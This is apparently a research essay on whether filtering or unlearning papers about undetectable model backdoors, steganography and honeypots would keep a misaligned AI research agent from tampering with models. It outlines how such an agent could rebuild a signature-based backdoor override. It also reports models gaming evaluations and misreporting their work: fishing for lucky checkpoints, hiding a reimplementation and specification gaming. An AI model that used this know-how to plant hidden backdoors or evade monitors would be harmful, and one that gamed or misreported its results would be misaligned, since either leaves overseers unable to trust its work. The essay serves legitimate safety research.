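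Auditors have the strongest case for access to the specialised papers. An auditor who does not know that random initial weights can hide a pattern has no reason to ask where the seed came from, and may take a clean result from a detector as proof that a model is safe. If a company removes this knowledge from all its agents, it also loses their help in checking for such backdoors.

### Recovering the signature construction from its parts

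Suppose an agent knows cryptography and machine learning but has never read about undetectable backdoors, and it is trying to give a successor a secret override. If it wrote a password into the code, anyone who read the code could use it. Login systems instead store a scrambled version of each password, from which nobody can feasibly recover a strong original. With this method, a reviewer could read the override code but not use the override, although anyone who saw the password once could use it again. A digital signature removes that weakness because it is valid for only one message.

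These steps are enough to arrive at the construction, and none requires an experiment. The proof that testers can't trigger the backdoor is short and applies the standard definition of a secure signature.

Yet people took years to put the parts together. Goldwasser and colleagues published the combination in 2022, citing a 1985 paper on digital signatures and attacks on machine-learning models from 2017. Perhaps the difficult step was to ask whether a backdoor could be provably undetectable, since few people worked in both cryptography and machine learning. A misaligned agent that wants to tamper with a model unnoticed would start with that question.

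The weight-level backdoors followed more quickly from the hardness results they needed. The lattice result behind the random Fourier features construction appeared in 2021, a year before the backdoor. Researchers showed in 2025 that collisions are hard to find in random compressing layers, and Bogdanov and colleagues built their backdoor on this in 2026. They describe the realisation that natural networks can have cryptographic properties as a contribution in itself. An agent without these papers would have to notice that some part of the network it was training had such properties.

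### Proofs and constructions in mathematics

AI models have recently solved far harder problems than the signature construction. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture states that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a square table of numbers in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table. The permanent is a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in its signs. Leslie Valiant posed the conjecture in 1979, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the two proofs seem to use similar techniques. If the two models worked separately, they found much the same approach to a problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

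Earlier that month, a model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. A researcher at the company Physical Superintelligence gave the problem to an AI system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that the system found a complete proof on the third day. The proof built on earlier work by Lovett, Zhang and Reimer, but its key step was a new inequality, which the system derived by pairing binary inputs.

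In both cases, people had already written down the exact statement to prove. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that, in the second case, Aaronson and Ambainis had also turned a question about quantum computers into a statement about polynomials and shown that proving the statement would settle the question. Aaronson (2026) dates the conjecture to 2009 in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, so the model started from a 17-year-old reformulation. An agent that had never read about undetectable backdoors would have no such statement. It would have to decide what "undetectable" should mean, choose a kind of network and think of a construction before it had anything to prove.

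AI has also produced constructions, though. Aaronson's post on the VP ≠ VNP proofs also describes a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It is the first algorithm to do this in time proportional to the size of the network without using randomness. Khanna, Putterman and Song, who published it, credit its main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had to design a procedure, which is closer to inventing a backdoor than proving a conjecture is. But computer scientists had specified decades earlier what the procedure should achieve.

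Some results look easy to reproduce once someone knows to look for them. In August 2026 an early version of Astra constructed non-sofic groups, algebraic objects whose existence had been an open question. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the older models Sol and Fable then constructed them too, in their ordinary chat interfaces. He concludes that often the only barrier is asking the right question. Similarly, The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce an unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

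Successes like these get more attention than failures, and OpenAI failed to solve other major problems it tried in August. But the tokens needed to find the ten solutions it published then would have cost only about $2,000 in total. If rederiving a backdoor takes a similar amount of effort, a research agent that already has a large computing budget will be able to afford it.

### Inventing machine-learning methods

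Models have done much worse at rediscovering a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to match a human invention they had never seen. The invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Each agent started from a strong existing method and had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

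GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement when both methods had the same running time, or 35% on a more generous count. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 gained almost nothing; it reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then presented this as progress.

Newer models came out while the study was under way, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. No model matched the original result, even when it had memorised the paper or been given the text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them.

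This is some evidence that removing a paper can deprive an agent of knowledge it can't easily replace. But Astra was also a newer model, so its knowledge of SDPO may explain only part of its lead. The study also covers only one invention, and agents might find others easier to reinvent.

Agents have done better when they could combine known ideas. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on training a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The agents worked offline and knew only that a better method existed. They started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, but the best ones ran and interpreted their experiments more carefully. None invented a fundamentally new method, as every ingredient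 resembled something already in the literature.

In another speed contest, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable introduced a technique that cut the time to train an image classifier from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds. It also violated the spirit of the task in several ways, and people had to regrade its work. Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 found no improvement.

### Which knowledge would stay removed

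The signature construction is more like the mathematical problems than like SDPO, because an agent can judge whether the design works by reasoning about it. Evaluating a new training method takes many expensive and noisy experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify, on which agents now make progress, from research more generally. The construction also recombines known parts, a kind of work that Prime Intellect's agents did well. Removing the papers would therefore probably not stop a capable agent from finding the construction if it had a reason to look.

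An agent could plausibly also work out a steganography scheme from what it knows about compression and encryption. A compression program turns text into random-looking bits, and running it backwards turns random-looking bits into text. The agent might need many attempts to make the tokens and arithmetic match.

Weight-level backdoors would be harder to rediscover. The agent would need to find a part of the network that training leaves unchanged, and a distribution that looks ordinary but hides a pattern. The general approach is well known, since many standard problems, such as planted clique, involve choosing the secret first and building the data around it. Proving that the pattern can't be detected is the difficult part. The agent might skip the proof and run a few statistical tests instead, but a pattern that passes its tests could fail the company's. The published papers don't provide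 such a proof for most modern networks either, which train all their layers.

Subliminal learning differs in that it was discovered by experiment. Few people would guess from first principles that lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls, and an agent would have to suspect the effect before testing for it. The poor results on SDPO are therefore more relevant here than the mathematical proofs. Removing the relevant knowledge might work better against deliberate use of subliminal learning than against signature backdoors, though it would not prevent accidental transfer.

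Removal also takes away the knowledge that a technique is possible. Prime Intellect's agents knew that a better method existed, and the models that reproduced other models' mathematics were working on questions that somebody had already answered. An agent that has never heard of undetectable backdoors lacks this encouragement, so it might give up early or decide that tampering is too likely to be discovered.

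### Making the agent do the work in the open

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed a method for confining sensitive knowledge to removable parts of a model. They argue that removing this knowledge is useful even if the model can learn it again. In their example, a model has to read a lot of virology before it can help with a biological weapon. The reading takes computing power, and the developer can monitor it and step in before the model gives dangerous instructions.

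The argument about computing power is weaker for signature backdoors, because an agent with a general knowledge of cryptography needs to read little. Monitoring the agent's working notes may still help. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's working notes described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its reruns. The companies' reviewers would have learned more from the working notes than from the reports. But a monitor has little to catch in a derivation of only a few steps, and a sufficiently capable model might not need to write it down.

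A company could measure how much the papers matter without training a new model. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues became public in July 2026, so it is not in the training data of models with an earlier cutoff. Researchers could put such a model in a sandbox without internet access and ask it to design an undetectable backdoor for the same kind of network. If it failed, they could give it one hint at a time until it succeeded, first that such a backdoor exists, then that the secret lies in the first layer. The fewer hints the model needed, the less a company would gain by removing the paper from training data.

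## How well filtering and unlearning separate this knowledge from general skill

Researchers have done little work on removing the knowledge behind these techniques in particular. In the closest study, O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover trained language models from scratch with and without text relevant to subversion. They report that the models trained without it lacked much of that knowledge but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from other subjects, mostly biology and medicine, with a few studies of cybersecurity and source code.

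Biology is probably an easier case, because a model that has never read about viruses can hardly rediscover the facts, whereas a model could probably assemble the signature backdoor from standard parts without having read about it. A research agent also doesn't need virology, but it does need cryptography and secure programming, and a careless filter for backdoor research would damage those skills.

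### Filtering documents

The simplest method is to delete whole documents before training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025) did this at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had a small language model score every document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold. They then pretrained one model on the filtered data and another on the same amount of unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%, but did not significantly lower scores on tests of code, prose, mathematics, natural science or general knowledge.

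C was therefore close to zero, but T was only 2.9 percentage points. Guessing gives 25%, and the filtered model still scored two-thirds as far above that as the unfiltered model did. When Chen and colleagues had the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet review the documents that the small model had flagged, filtering slightly raised the score on harmful questions instead of reducing it. Sonnet had been the most accurate classifier in tests, but a language model had written the test documents, and real documents may be quite different.

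In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed much more of the knowledge they targeted. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen", or about 8% of the main dataset. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

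O'Brien and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development. Anyone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also gave a harder test, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. A test of backdoor knowledge would need similar precautions, since a model that reasons well can often spot the plausible answer to a question about cryptography without having read the relevant paper.

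The blocklist would be harder to write for backdoors than for biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. "Pathogen" is rare outside biology and medicine, but "key", "trigger" and "signature" are common in ordinary programming text. A filter that deleted every document containing two of these words would remove much of what a security agent has to learn.

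### Filtering tokens

Deleting whole documents is also an imprecise way to remove an idea that fits into one sentence. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the language model GPT-2 learned some basic French, although its developers had trained it on English documents, because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. A document filter that caught every such phrase would have to delete a great deal of English. Similarly, a security textbook might mention in passing that a signature scheme can hide a backdoor in a model, and a company would want to remove that remark and keep the book.

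Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. A classifier judged each token by the text on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can belong to virology or to computer security. In one version, the model still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

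With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut in computing power, and both factors grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but showed no noticeable loss in the humanities or sciences unrelated to medicine. With an equivalent filter for backdoor research, the small loss would probably be in cryptography and the study of attacks on models.

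The results depend on good labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford added random errors, filtering quickly became much less effective. Removing more tokens could make up for a poor classifier, but it also raised the model's error on the text they wanted it to learn. They also think much larger models might learn a removed subject from the few passages a filter misses.

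Developers may also want an agent to recognise the subject it doesn't know, so that it can decline a task or call in a person. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. After training with placeholders, a model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. However, the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. An agent without knowledge of backdoors might likewise learn to flag any unfamiliar cryptography in a model, but have trouble telling a proof of ownership from an attack.

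### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering produces a model without the knowledge, but an auditor looking for backdoors needs a model that has it. Training both models from scratch is very expensive. Shilov and colleagues instead confine the knowledge to a small part of one model, and developers can delete or keep that part after training.

Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and chose biology as the subject to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 other units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles could change any weight. After training, the researchers removed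 the biology by setting the reserved weights to zero.

Unlike filtering, the method still works when some labels are missing. Once training on the labelled articles has made the reserved part good at biology, unlabelled passages about biology also mostly change that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter using the same labels would have let all of that text through. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leak into the rest of the model was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text.

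The method slowed training on general knowledge by 5% or 6%. It also preserved more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a strict filter that removed those subjects along with biology. The researchers used only models that were tiny by current standards, and measured only how well those models predicted text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds one small module per sensitive subject to each layer. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but changes the shared weights only part of the time. With four subjects, a company gets 16 combinations of knowledge from one training run, whereas filtering would require 16 runs.

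The compute ratio shows how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted a subject equally well. In a first experiment with children's stories, a model that had never read stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM without the relevant module scored 0.61. Both scored about 0.95 on the other stories. Even a perfect filter therefore leaves a model that predicts the removed subject fairly well, because most of what it needs is ordinary English. Similarly, most of a paper on undetectable backdoors is standard cryptography and machine learning. A company would need to test directly for the one idea that matters, because a model could lose it and still predict the paper almost as well as before, or keep it and predict the rest badly.

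Roland and colleagues then used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, and performance on general text stayed close to an ordinary model's. When they removed half the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects the model was meant to lack and filtering scored 0.85. They chose those labels at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual cases, such as a remark about backdoors in an article on something else.

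The cybersecurity result is the most relevant, but it is limited evidence about security skill. The cybersecurity texts were research papers, and the score for general text combines web pages, code and papers on other subjects, so it could hide a loss in something as narrow as secure programming. The removed share grows with model size when each model is compared with an ordinary model of the same size, but Roland and colleagues report that bigger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they are supposed to lack. The researchers don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models. They also warn that if the unwanted knowledge overlaps heavily with the wanted knowledge, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

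### Resistance to retraining

In retraining tests, knowledge removed by filtering has usually been much harder to restore than knowledge removed by unlearning. Earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps of training on the forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about weapons-related biology, and the models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues' model needed 350 steps to recover its biology knowledge after either strict filtering or deletion of the reserved weights. It needed only 50 after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the target subject.

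Ordinary further training can also restore hidden knowledge by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, another unlearning method, which pushes the model's internal activity on the target subject away from its original direction. Its effect soon wore off when they trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. The filtered models did not regain any biology knowledge this way. This matters for research agents because companies keep training them on new code and tasks.

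In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during pretraining. After every 50 steps on filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to predict them as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. With filtering alone, the model needed only 0.10 million. The model with unlearning also did somewhat worse on biology questions than the filtering-only model.

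Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of that model's pretraining data, and far below the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. The results probably differ because the researchers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles just by learning their vocabulary and style, but answering the questions about weapons-related biology requires particular facts.

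*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the idea that removing information guarantees slow relearning. Its extreme example is a model whose last step multiplies all its internal features by zero and adds a constant. Every input gets the same output, so the output contains no information about the right answer. But the features are still there, and a single training step can be enough to put them to use again.

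Their main argument is that the same model can have many different sets of weights. A transformer computes how relevant each earlier word is by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If someone doubles all the queries and halves all the keys, the products stay the same, just as 6 × 4 equals 12 × 2. The model gives exactly the same answers and contains the same information, but gradient descent now changes the two groups of weights at different rates, so the model may learn faster or slower.

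Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They trained each for 293 steps on some of the WMDP biology questions, then tested it on those questions and on others. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
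| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own, which is a strong claim to base on a small experiment. On the other questions, the faster filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one, although results varied by several points from run to run. The second row is more troubling for anyone who wants to check a removal, because that model had read all the biology, yet after retraining it scored no better on the other questions than the filtered model. Roger's check, which retrains a model on some removed facts and tests it on others, can therefore show that knowledge is still present, but a poor result does not prove that it is gone, so a company would have to try several versions of the same weights.

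### Knowledge supplied in context

Resistance to retraining matters most when a company releases a model's weights to the public. It matters less for a research agent, because an agent that could retrain itself on papers about backdoors would already have the papers and could much more easily read them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use biology knowledge supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but it also failed when the models were retrained as well as given the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness as filtering.

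Picking an answer out of an abstract is much easier than carrying out a method. In Epoch AI's test, no agent matched the human training method even with the full paper, and a weight-level backdoor might be similarly hard to implement. The signature backdoor would not be, because an agent with general security skill might need only a one-sentence description, which it could come across in a web search or a code comment.

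A company can also use this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter a model's training data and then let it consult a database of sensitive material only when it works for trusted users. An AI company could similarly give a library of papers on backdoors to its auditing agents but not to the agents that train its models. It would also have to control what the training agents read on the internet.

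### The cost to security and programming skill

Of the well-studied subjects, cybersecurity is the closest to the knowledge in question. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed cybersecurity knowledge from two trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the unlearning methods RMU, circuit breaking and ELM, each of which needs a set of example texts on the subject. They tried one set compiled by experts and several they had generated with another language model, including a simple one made by asking for key facts about a keyword.

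The table shows some results for Mistral 7B. The first column has scores on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, which the model was supposed to forget. The second has scores on computer security questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the third has scores on mathematical word problems.

| Version | Cybersecurity (forget) | Computer security (keep) | Mathematics (keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.5% | 66.0% | 50.2% |
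| RMU, keyword texts | 23.0% | 65.0% | 49.6% |
| RMU, expert texts | 24.4% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Circuit breaking, keyword texts | 24.9% | 51.7% | 47.7% |
| ELM, expert texts | 26.5% | 43.0% | 41.1% |
| Circuit breaking, expert texts | 26.0% | 26.0% | 3.7% |

All five versions scored close to chance on the cybersecurity questions, so T is nearly the same for all of them. C on the neighbouring subject ranges from 1 to 40 points. Depending on the method and the example texts, unlearning either destroyed ordinary security knowledge or hardly affected it.

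An average score can hide such a loss, so a company that checked only the average could deploy a security agent without noticing the problem. After circuit breaking with the expert texts, Llama 3 8B's average on mathematics, trivia and general knowledge changed by only 0.4%, but it got just 22.7% of the computer security questions right, which is worse than guessing. Another unlearned version of the same model got 79%.

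RMU did best in the table, but its effect also wore off after 50 steps in the Wikipedia experiment. It may cause little loss of general skill partly because it removes so little. The same doubt applies to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025), which sharply reduced scores on the WMDP cybersecurity questions with negligible loss on questions about general computing. Its method makes a model interpret a question about the forbidden subject as an ordinary one. That may be a good way to stop a user from extracting an answer, but it is less reassuring if the concern is what an agent could do with knowledge that is still in its weights.

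Unlearning has done more damage to programming. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, used four existing methods to make a model forget particular copyrighted code. The methods succeeded about 90% of the time, but the model's general ability to write code fell by more than 60%. Some versions of the model refused to write code at all, repeated line breaks or produced programs with broken syntax. Jiang and colleagues think code is especially fragile because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running.

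PROD, an unlearning method, lowers the probability of the unwanted code and raises that of the other continuations the model already considered likely. In its developers' tests, it preserved much more programming ability than the older methods and was the only one to withstand attempts to recover the code. It also removes insecure code and calls to outdated software libraries. But all of these targets are specific pieces of text. A signature backdoor can consist entirely of secure, well-written code that any security engineer might produce. A company would therefore have to remove the idea of putting the signature check inside a model, which a list of forbidden code can't specify.

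Filtering has done less harm to programming skill than unlearning has, but it was tested under easier conditions. Chen and colleagues saw no significant effect on code after removing text about weapons, which has little to do with programming. Multiple-choice questions and prediction scores are also poor measures of practical skill. To find out how much a filter for backdoor research weakens an agent's security work, a company would have to give the filtered agent real tasks, such as finding a planted flaw in an update or reviewing the code that checks a login.

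### Whether to exclude safety research

Some developers of these methods want to use them against misalignment. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage. Rathi and Radford mention removing information about monitoring a model's written reasoning and about honeypots, which are tests disguised as real opportunities to misbehave. They expect their results to apply to this material too. O'Brien began by trying to measure how much discussion of control and evaluation methods there is in popular training datasets.

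*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* went much further in 2023 and proposed excluding research on machine learning as well as safety. A research agent trained under that rule could hardly do its job. The result from O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover is encouraging because it suggests a company can remove material on subversion and keep the machine learning.

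A capable agent may work out some of the removed ideas for itself. If it knows that people test software, it will probably suspect that they test agents too, and it might guess that some of the tests are disguised. It would find it much harder to guess which actions raise an alarm or how often a person reads the logs. Companies can keep many such details out of training data by not publishing them, but outside researchers then can't check whether the safeguards work.

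The purpose of the removal also matters. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, from propensities, which are general tendencies such as rudeness or complying with harmful requests. Filtering worked well for knowledge of biology. But when other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to understand such behaviour to avoid it. Removing descriptions of honeypots to keep an agent ignorant of them is therefore closer to the biology experiments than removing stories of treacherous machines to make it loyal. There is some evidence for the second aim too, since O'Brien and others report in separate work that pretraining on text about misaligned AIs makes models less aligned, and that text about well-behaved AIs has the opposite effect.

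Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry that a model without this knowledge can't help with alignment research, which includes searching for backdoors. Companies increasingly rely on AI for that research. They propose keeping the knowledge in a separate model and guarding that model more heavily. Modular training could avoid the need for a second training run, since the two versions would differ only in whether a module is present. But the guarded version would know how to tamper with other models and would work on their safety, so a company would have good reason to keep it away from those models' weights, training data and random seeds.
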